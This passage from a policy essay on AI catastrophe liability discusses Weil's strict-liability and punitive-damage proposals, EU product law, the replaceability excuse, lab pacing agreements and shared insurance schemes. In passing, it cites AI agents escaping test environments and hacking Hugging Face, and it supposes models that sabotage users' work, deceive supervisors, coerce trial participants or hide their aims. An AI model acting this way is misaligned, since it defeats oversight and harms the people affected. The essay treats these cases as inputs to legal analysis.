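The legal scholar Gabriel Weil is much keener on lawsuits. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he discusses his proposal to let people sue AI companies over disasters that were nearly catastrophic. But his *The limits of liability* (2024) excludes a case very like A's, in which a developer at or near the frontier releases information about its model and how it was trained. This helps lagging developers catch up, and the leaders respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil writes that it would not be "appropriate or feasible" to hold the first developer liable for the harm that follows, because the causal chain is too attenuated.

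This would not be feasible because a court would have to estimate how fast the leaders would have moved without the disclosure, and whether the extra speed caused the particular accident. Weil says less about why it would be inappropriate. One reason might be that developers would publish less, including safety research that rivals could use. His concession covers a race that a disclosure has accelerated, but doesn't obviously cover a developer whose released weights are running inside the system that did the damage.

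Weil lists other limits of liability. It doesn't reward A for safety research that benefits everyone, so he suggests prizes and subsidies. It has little effect on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to politics than to money. Strict rules in one country could drive development to another. And if a disaster would be too large for anyone to pay for, liability works only if smaller accidents come first. Weil still thinks liability should be the centerpiece of AI governance, so he treats these limits as gaps for other policies to fill.

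### Could European product law reach an earlier model?

New European rules on defective products are stricter on those early in the chain. They apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. American law is often less strict about design. *How Should AI Liability Work*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that influential guidance for American judges calls for weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

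The directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. If a defective component makes a larger product defective, victims can claim the full amount from the maker of the component or the maker of the product. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, it is one that changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and that also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

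Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage, as when a hacker exploits a weakness in a product. If a defect in A's product helped cause the disaster, A could not reduce what it owed the victim by blaming B's bad decisions.

But A's work would have to count as a product, and much of it wouldn't. The directive excludes information and "the mere source code of software", so publishing a method creates no liability. Attracting investors or winning customers doesn't either. Distillation is probably outside the directive too, because B's model learns from A's answers but contains none of A's software.

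Released weights are a harder case. The text never mentions them, but a working AI system that A supplies commercially is a product even if it is free. Open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt. If B builds its system around A's model, that model could be a component. Victims would then have to show that a defect in A's model made B's system defective. A could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose later or came from B's design, and B's further training might well amount to a substantial modification. The victims would have a better case if A's model had a hidden tendency to sabotage its users' work that survived B's training.

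A's license could also matter. A product remains within its manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" modifications by others. When a substantial modification within A's control makes the product defective, A can't defend itself by saying that the defect arose later. A license that expressly lets anyone retrain the model looks a lot like consent, so A might be liable for some of what B did to the weights. That would be a surprising result, and a court might avoid it by extending a passage in the preamble, under which merely making it technically possible to integrate a product with others is not consent.

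The directive might also apply if B used A's model as a research tool and the model inserted a flaw into B's system. Anthropic has warned its investors of a similar risk within its own products. In B's case, A's model would be the defective product, and the victims need not have been A's customers. They would still have to prove that the flaw led to their injuries. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult, the court would have to presume the link once they showed it was likely, and A could then try to rebut that presumption.

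So the directive could make the maker of an earlier model liable, but only if that model was defective. It doesn't cover a sound product that makes a dangerous successor easier to build, which was A's situation in the original example. Individuals can claim only for death, injury, lost personal data and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and businesses can't claim for their own losses. Claims usually expire 10 years after the product went on the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear.

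### When enablers have to pay

Courts sometimes hold people liable for enabling a wrong that someone else freely commits. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a person who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend may have to compensate the pedestrian whom the friend runs over. The loan was careless because the friend was likely to drive badly, so the bad driving doesn't excuse the lender. Gardner's example is the English case of *Dorset Yacht* (1970), in which young offenders on a government outing vandalized some yachts. The government could be responsible because the offenders might be expected to do just that sort of thing.

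A is most like the car's owner if it sells its best research model to a developer it knows skips safety tests. Releasing weights to everyone is less similar, because A knows that some people will remove the safeguards but not who they are. Publishing a general method is even less similar. A also differs from the government, which had custody of the offenders, because A has no authority over B.

Some critics question whether a free choice should break the chain at all. Gardner finds it hard to see why a later person's contribution should cancel an earlier person's. Honoré reports a related criticism, that deciding whether the chain has broken is really deciding who should bear the loss. Suppose a careless driver injures a pedestrian and the hospital then makes the injury worse. On this view, the court should ask directly whether the hospital alone should bear the risk of its mistakes, instead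 of asking how abnormal they were.

Even if the law is right not to hold A liable, A may still be to blame. Accomplices usually help people who are acting freely, and people still blame them for helping. A bank that leaves its vault open overnight is responsible to its depositors for a theft, even though the thieves chose to steal.

A tax doesn't imply wrongdoing, so A could owe one on the risk it adds even if no victim could ever sue A. The European directive also lets governments compensate victims of defective products when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public revenue. A levy on manufacturers could fund this compensation.

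There is still an economic argument for charging only B. If B had to pay for all the damage its system did, it would have good reason to release the system only when the expected benefits exceeded the expected damage. A well-informed B would then have no incentive to use A's methods for a release that was bad on balance, so there would be no need to charge A as well. But this assumes that B can pay. If B is worth $20 billion and its system causes $100 billion of damage, B has no financial reason to take the other $80 billion into account.

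## The case that others would build it anyway

B can't pay for the whole disaster, which is a reason to charge A too. But A may reply that its conduct made no difference. If A had released nothing, Company C would have published the same methods a month later, B would have rushed to beat C instead, and the disaster would have happened at about the same time.

Replaceability is the claim that if one developer held back, another would do the same work at about the same time. Developers often conflate it with a more ambitious claim, that a careful company at the frontier makes the outcome better than if it left the field to others. The two claims are in some tension, because a company that makes no difference can't make things better. To hold both, a company has to mean that its work doesn't affect when powerful AI arrives but does affect how safe that AI is.

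In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. OpenAI said in its announcement that the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. Musk later left. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and founded a rival company, xAI. He has since said that AI is happening "whether I do it or not".

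Musk gave no argument for his remark, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be difficult and risky. Their reasons were that the potential gains are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of organizations trying is growing quickly, and the technology is already heading toward it. They thought that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

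These are reasons to expect that somebody will build it eventually, but replaceability also requires somebody to do A's work at about the same time. The best evidence for that is how close together the developers are. Dario Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and are even closer to each other. If a leading developer quit, others would probably reach its level within months. But they might take longer than if it had stayed, because they would lack its published methods and the pressure of competing with it.

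### Whether a replaceable contribution counts

The classic discussion of this excuse is Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. A hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, and few people would accept it. Even so, Glover thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse hard to refute.

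Glover distinguishes the argument that others would do it anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter, and he rejects the excuse. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans. The bandits then develop moral doubts, so when they return a week later, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit takes enough from anyone to notice, but the villagers end up as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it. Each bandit is therefore responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which equals the loss of one whole lunch.

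Speeding up AI can work in the same way. If ten developers each bring a dangerous system forward by five weeks, together they take almost a year away from everyone who is trying to prepare. Developer A therefore can't dismiss its five weeks as too few to count. But it can still argue that a rival would have caused the same speedup, just as a bandit might argue that another bandit was waiting to take any bean he left.

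Glover doesn't think it helps to respond by asking what would happen if everybody acted like that, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible, but if every scientist took only those weapons jobs that someone equally qualified would otherwise take, nothing would change. Ignoring what others will actually do can also be disastrous. A country that disarms because it would be good if all countries did may be destroyed by one that doesn't. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first has the same structure.

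In one of the cases in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Each shooter can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. On his account, the people who did the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

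Now suppose that A, C and a third company, D, all develop the same dangerous method at about the same time, and B could have used any of the three versions. Each company can correctly say that its own restraint would have changed nothing, because the other two developed the method as well. If that were a sufficient excuse, it would excuse all three, and nobody would be responsible for a method that exists only because of them. On Parfit's view, the three companies did the harm together, since B would have had no method if they had all refused.

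This explains how A can be guilty along with the others, but not what A should do if C and D won't stop. Some would say A should refuse regardless. Glover discusses a line from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. Glover finds this attitude too concerned with one's own virtue when other people suffer for it. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers will kill twenty captives unless a traveler shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will live. Glover thinks that refusing in order to avoid doing wrong oneself would lead to nineteen avoidable deaths.

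But if A is perfectly replaceable, nobody's life depends on whether it takes part. C would deliver the same benefits and dangers, and only A's owners and staff would lose if A refused. Replaceability could at most make it permissible for A to do the work, and it gives no reason why A should do it rather than C.

Glover's main objection to the weapons scientist is that accepting the job and refusing it have different outcomes, even if someone else would take it. The scientist could do something useful instead. A refusal on principle might also make such work less respectable, and would leave the scientist free to campaign against it without seeming hypocritical. Some effects reinforce themselves, as in a run on a currency, where each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. If A left the race, its engineers could work on safety, and other companies or their employees might follow.

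There is some evidence that refusals have this effect. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI became more cautious in September after resignations and warnings from former researchers. Its agents had also recently broken out of test environments, so the resignations may not have been the main cause. Glover admits that such side effects won't always be decisive. He imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers, whose refusal would influence nobody, though a refusal by somebody as famous as Bertrand Russell might. A startup far behind the frontier could plausibly compare itself to the obscure scientist, but Anthropic and OpenAI could not.

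### What a careful developer would have to achieve

Anthropic's founders wanted to be influential. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company was meant to make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without Anthropic. He calls the method a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would publish safety techniques for others to adopt, share its risk analyses with the public, and attract talented people by behaving responsibly, so that competitors would have to match it.

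Amodei says explicitly that this doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. In his main example, he asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This makes the world safer only if A causes rivals to adopt practices that reduce the risk. Amodei's account is some evidence that rivals respond, though he has a strong interest in that conclusion. Rivals might copy whatever impresses job candidates and neglect less visible precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment tactic overall but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about what recruits care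 about.

The good influence also has to outweigh the harm A does by speeding everyone up. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension" in this strategy, which works best for the leading company even though being ahead accelerates the field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster would be 10% without A. If A leads, the faster race adds 2 percentage points and A's good example removes 3, so the chance falls to 9%. If the example removed only 1 point, the chance would rise to 11%. Nobody can measure either effect precisely enough to be sure whether A's lead raises or lowers the risk.

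Even in the favorable case, A might do better by not leading. If A stayed slightly behind, it might add only half a point and still remove 2, bringing the chance down to 8.5%. A's existence could therefore make the world safer even if A is wrong to lead. Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent for a developer that isn't leading, and Mowshowitz uses this against him, arguing that Anthropic's racing encourages others to race too, which is a poor trade if the safety standard they are racing towards is inadequate.

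A company can be the most careful in its industry and still not be careful enough. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to think that soon no lab may be careful enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". If a company's rivals match its precautions and the precautions don't work, the company has mostly just sped up AI development.

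A also has to remain careful when doing so hurts its business. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite such losses, but says that at other times it doesn't. The promise to stop matters only if the company would recognize that AI couldn't be built safely even when its staff and investors had a great deal to lose.

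Individual researchers face a smaller version of the same choice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written extensively about the risk of AI seeking power, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he might do the most for safety from inside a frontier company, though he was quite uncertain about this. He took this view even though he considered the risk of catastrophe very serious and supported restraint in developing AI's capabilities.

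Carlsmith has a better claim than Anthropic to be making things safer. The company would train Claude without him, and shaping Claude's character probably does little to speed up the race. So he could be right to join even if Anthropic is wrong to compete at the frontier. But someone well known for worrying about AI lends his employer credibility and may help it recruit others. Glover counts this kind of side effect against the weapons scientist.

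Carlsmith also accepted shares in Anthropic. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* objected that someone in his position shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if he concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. Carlsmith acknowledged that the shares could distort his incentives, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. Anthropic's managers have the same conflict when they judge whether their company makes the world safer, and they can't easily free the company from needing the money.

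### Restraint by agreement

The replaceability argument depends on A deciding alone while everyone else carries on, which is no longer the case under a rule that covers everyone. In the earlier example, A could earn $6 million from a release with an expected cost to outsiders of $10 million. Suppose that C would make an identical release if A didn't. A $10 million tax on A alone would not prevent the harm, because A would hold back and C would go ahead. If both companies faced the tax, neither would release, and nobody else would take their place.

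Developers and their employees have increasingly asked for such rules. In July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In September, Altman talked to his staff about a voluntary pause that OpenAI would coordinate with its rivals, according to Siddiqui. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

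On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals. Amodei's essay outlines American legislation with five elements:

- developers would have to assess the risks of their models;
- they would have to test the models and submit to audits;
- outside evaluators would work inside every company, as Anthropic has already agreed to for itself;
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design ever better successors;
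- government and industry would pace the frontier as a whole.

Amodei presents Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model as part of a first, voluntary step towards these rules. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. His plan accounts for replaceability without assuming in advance that China won't cooperate.

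OpenAI's proposal has two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improved. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

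Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of what it would forbid today, but publicly asking for shared limits makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse them if its rivals agree.

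Altman and Brockman also write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. If another company could build the same system, OpenAI would not protect anybody by keeping this promise alone. They therefore ask every frontier lab to make the same commitment, and want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind. They say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

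A can test whether the others would build it anyway without stopping alone. It can offer to slow down if C and D do the same, with outside inspectors to catch cheating. If they refuse, A can carry on and has lost little by asking. If they accept, A's excuse that they would build it anyway was false. So replaceability might excuse A for continuing, but only after an honest offer has failed.

Getting a useful agreement could still be very hard. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how difficult it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how. The participants would also have to worry about developers outside the agreement. OpenAI's *AI policy window* expects models from around the world, including open-weight ones, to come increasingly close to today's frontier. On Amodei's figures, an agreement among American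 companies alone could slow them by perhaps 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. The American companies could use the excuse that outsiders would do the work anyway only for delays longer than that lead, and only if China hadn't joined.

Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence makes it harder for his own company to argue that others would build the same systems anyway. If rivals copy its safety practices to attract recruits, they might copy its delays too, particularly if employees at several companies already want to slow down. A developer that claims to make its whole industry safer can't easily claim that it has no effect on how fast the industry moves.

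The claim that another developer would have done the same work is also a poor reason for a developer not to pay compensation. A thief who proves that another thief was about to take the same car still has to return it. The comparison is imperfect because the developer's profits aren't stolen, but the developer does keep the money from work it says another would have done. If the other developer had done that work, it would have received the profits and owed the compensation.

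## Liability and insurance for risks created now

Liability for a disaster is worth little if the liable company can't pay. Suppose Company B is worth $20 billion and is about to deploy a system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 trillion divided by 100,000, or $100 million. But B can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $200,000. If $3 million of testing would remove the danger, B would save money by skipping the tests.

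Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay all the damages it is liable for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Insurance adds only a little to what a company can pay. Gabriel Weil said on the podcast AXRP that current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that would cover 1,000 deaths.

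Nobody could sue over human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe could still leave the legal system unable to award damages. A developer's managers would suffer in such a disaster too, but this gives them far too little reason for caution. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a 1 in a million chance of them is an expected loss of $80 billion, even without counting future generations.

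### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The argument for making B pay is that B is probably the cheapest cost avoider, since its tests cost $3 million. Suppose Company A could also have prevented the disaster by keeping its weights private, but would have lost $20 million in sales. Making B pay would then provide the same protection as making A pay, for $17 million less.

Liability can work even if nobody outside a company knows about its tests, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to avoid it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, relies heavily on this point. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so regulators can't prescribe the steps, and companies understand their own systems better than regulators do. Sometimes the cheapest precaution may be to wait six months until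 researchers have better tools for examining models.

But the argument assumes that the party who can prevent the harm also has enough money for liability to deter it, and B doesn't. Holding A liable instead would hardly help, because A would have to be worth more than $2 trillion before a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything outweighed $20 million in sales.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

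Weil proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and extra damages after near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, both of which already carry strict liability.

In a negligence case, B's victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injuries. If B had run all the standard tests, the victims would probably lose, even if B's engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Courts also rarely consider whether the defendant should have been doing the activity at all. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. So negligence law gives B little reason to hold back a system that nobody knows how to make safe. Strict liability gives B that reason, and it also rewards B for discovering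 precautions that aren't yet standard.

Anthropic suggested a weaker rule in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. Under this rule, a developer would share liability for an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. Weil replies that best practices may not be good enough, since Anthropic describes them in the same letter as a subject of original research. The rule would also do nothing about catastrophes that leave nobody able to sue.

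Weil thinks courts could extend strict liability to frontier AI without new legislation, but he doesn't expect them to treat software development as abnormally dangerous. His critics worry that strict liability would slow innovation. He answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if developers can charge for the benefits, but some benefits go to people who never pay, such as patients cured by a discovery that everyone is free to use. Weil would encourage that work with subsidies and prizes rather than by exempting developers from liability.

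He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities increase. B could not deploy its system unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would help most with managers who think the danger is imaginary, because an insurer with money at stake might disagree. B would also start paying for the risk on the first day instead of after an accident.

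For the largest disasters, though, insurers have the same problem as B. An insurer that sells B a $10 billion policy would bear only 0.1% of a $10 trillion loss. The fair premium for this risk would be $100,000, which is far too little to make B buy $3 million of tests.

### Paying for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil proposes that when B's system does some smaller, related harm, B should have to pay for the catastrophe it risked. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, and he wants them to do so after these near misses.

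His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough participants honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss was $2 billion. Split among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

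In B's case, the expected loss is $100 million. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that a near miss will occur and lead to a successful lawsuit. If the punitive damages are $400 million, B expects to pay a quarter of that, or $100 million, which equals the expected loss. B can now save money by spending $3 million on the tests.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

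S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay for, here $100 million. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from B's conduct. If the near miss would do $20 million of harm to a single hospital, CP is $20 million. The near miss has a 1 in 4 chance of happening, so CT is a quarter of that, or $5 million. CP divided by CT is 4, so if EP equals EA, S is 4 times N, or $400 million.

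However, Weil also writes that estimating CT means finding out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. On that reading, CT is $20 million and the award falls to $100 million. B would then expect to pay only $25 million for a $100 million risk. The clinical trial example has the same problem, since total punitive damages of $2 billion match the risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. The formula works only if CT is the harm expected in advance.

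The last fraction depends on how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this value across all compensable harms.

Suppose B's system could fail in two ways, each with a 1 in 4 chance of doing $20 million of harm. It could deceive its supervisors, which has a link of 1 to the catastrophe, or it could miscalculate drug doses, which has a link of 0.2. CT is now $10 million and EA is 0.6. The formula gives about $333 million to the victim of the deception and $67 million to the victim of the dosing error. B still expects to pay $100 million in total, but most of it is for the deception, which is more closely linked to the catastrophe.

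The weights divide the catastrophic risk among the cases without changing its total. If B could be sued only for dosing errors, EP would equal EA and one error would cost B the full $400 million, although fixing such errors would do little to prevent a catastrophe. This rule stops B from escaping liability for the catastrophic risk by fixing only the failures that get it sued, though it looks harsh. If B halves the chance of a near miss without changing the catastrophic risk, the award doubles to $800 million and B's expected liability stays at $100 million.

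That protection is limited because B can pay only $20 billion. Once the chance of a near miss falls below 1 in 200, the award under the formula exceeds that amount, and B gains by making near misses even rarer, paying nothing if it eliminates them.

### Rare warnings, juries and the Constitution

Near-miss damages therefore depend on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil calculates that punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to 10 times that loss if there are 10. B's example assumes a generous 25,000 near misses per catastrophe. If there were only 10, the award would have to be $1 trillion.

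Nobody knows the true ratio. A clumsy or impatient system might well be caught doing something minor first, but one that could hide its aims until it could do serious damage might give no warning. Weil points out that his plan can work even if companies never suffer a near miss, as long as they expect that they might.

One warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. An advocacy group later sued OpenAI, seeking a court order against further intrusions but no money (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Even if the group wins, the case won't establish how much a developer should pay for a near miss.

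A jury would find it very hard to set the damages. If the victims' expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and B's expert puts it at 1 in 10 million, the damages in the original example range from $4 million to $40 billion. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one whether the system could do it and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for N. The jury should use only what B knew or should have known when it deployed the system, though jurors who have just heard from injured people may find that hard.

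Weil has two good replies. First, regulators would need an estimate of the risk too, and they would have to make it before seeing how the system failed. Second, juries don't have to be accurate every time, because B's behavior depends on what it expects to pay on average. But the errors don't fully cancel out. If a jury awards $40 billion by mistake, the victims can collect only the $20 billion that B has, whereas B keeps everything it saves when a jury awards too little.

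The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving juries less discretion by basing damages on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. The more items an incident meets, the higher the damages. Weil finds the rule arbitrary, partly because it gives every item the same weight. He is open to a legislature enacting a better formula, but doesn't think anyone has one yet.

The legal obstacles are probably larger. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and B may have been careful. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of these awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. B's $400 million would be 20 times the hospital's compensation, and the clinical trial award would be 200 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added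 that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and those people would include nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

Weil sees the purpose of punitive damages as deterrence rather than punishment. The law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for cases in which a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts didn't adopt their view. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect judges to follow him either. A statute would have a better chance because it would give companies fair notice of what they might have to pay.

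### Making other developers cover the rest

In October 2025, Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a different solution, which he calls shared residual liability. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest.

If Company B causes $1.52 trillion of damage and its $20 billion goes to the victims, $1.5 trillion remains unpaid. If Companies A, C and D have risk weights of 50, 30 and 20, A owes $750 billion of that, C $450 billion and D $300 billion. Friedman would calculate the weights from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American banks similarly pay more for deposit insurance if they are riskier.

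Friedman hopes that the companies would watch each other. Company C would have a reason to demand that company B submit to audits, and to give B any safety technique that might prevent a disaster. The companies could also insure one another on condition that each met certain standards, as large American law firms do. Safety agreements among competitors might raise antitrust concerns, so he suggests an explicit exemption.

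One objection is that C and D would pay for harm they didn't cause. Friedman models the scheme on state insurance guaranty associations, through which solvent insurers pay the customers of a failed one. But these associations usually limit what each member pays in a year, and they pay out far less than $300 billion. The contributor-pays principle can't justify charging a company that did nothing to help B. A better justification is that C may be able to prevent B's disaster more cheaply than a regulator could, but only if B lets C see what B is doing. C also bears only 30% of the excess, so it has a financial incentive to spend only up to 30 cents to prevent each dollar of expected harm.

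The weights may not give developers a reason to be careful either. Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a company is. If D doubled its safety testing, those numbers would stay the same, so a careful developer could owe more than a reckless one with fewer customers.

Sharing liability could also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to make the others pay only after B has lost everything. B would then be as careful as it is under ordinary liability, so any improvement would have to come from pressure by A, C and D. Friedman himself has doubts about this threshold, because B might be close to a safety breakthrough, or less scrupulous companies might buy its assets. He suggests that the others could instead pay losses above a fixed sum, as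 a loan to B. That might save a useful company, but it would also give every large developer a reason to claim that it was too important to fail.

Four similar companies can together pay only about four times as much as one. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably also make AI share prices collapse, so companies A, C and D would have the least money when payment was due. They would owe nothing unless a court first held B liable.

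### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments can pay more than companies, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already takes a similar approach to nuclear power in the United States. It requires plant operators to buy insurance and limits their liability, so the public in effect bears any loss above the limit.

Weil thinks limiting liability would be a mistake for frontier AI. A limit makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but it removes the operator's reason to prevent the largest accidents. Strict regulation can make up for this at a nuclear plant because engineers know how to run one safely, but nobody can write equivalent rules for very capable AI.

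Cristian Trout tried to meet this objection in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He proposed that the government make every developer buy insurance, priced according to risk, for catastrophes that private insurers won't cover. B would pay $100 million, or nothing if it ran the tests. The government would set the price by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the other experts had predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research.

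A fee of this kind would work almost like a corrective tax. It doesn't require a near miss, a jury or a court that survives the disaster, but like the tax, it would depend on someone estimating the risk in advance. Honest experts could all be wrong, and no catastrophe has happened that would let anyone check their estimates.

Governments also tend to charge too little for insurance when the customers complain. For decades, the American flood insurance program charged many homeowners less than their risk warranted, and it had to borrow billions of dollars from the Treasury. AI developers are far better at lobbying than homeowners. If the fee were too low, the public would subsidize the risk it was trying to discourage.

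### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers have mostly considered simpler rules about who can sue whom. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue when those systems harm them. One provision would make a developer liable if its failure to take reasonable care is a proximate cause of the harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

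Hawley went further after AI agents began hacking real systems. On September 29, 2026, he announced a bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would also apply criminal hacking laws to AI companies and to anyone who uses an agent to commit a crime. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the legislation by October 1, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

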